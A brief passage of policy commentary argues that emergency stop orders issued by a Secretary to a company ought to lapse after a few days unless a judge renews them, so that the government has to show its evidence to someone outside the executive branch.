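These limits would work better if each order expired after a few days unless a judge renewed it. The Secretary could still act within minutes, and the company would still have to obey at once. But the government would soon have to show its evidence to someone outside the executive branch, and again each time it wanted to extend the stop.
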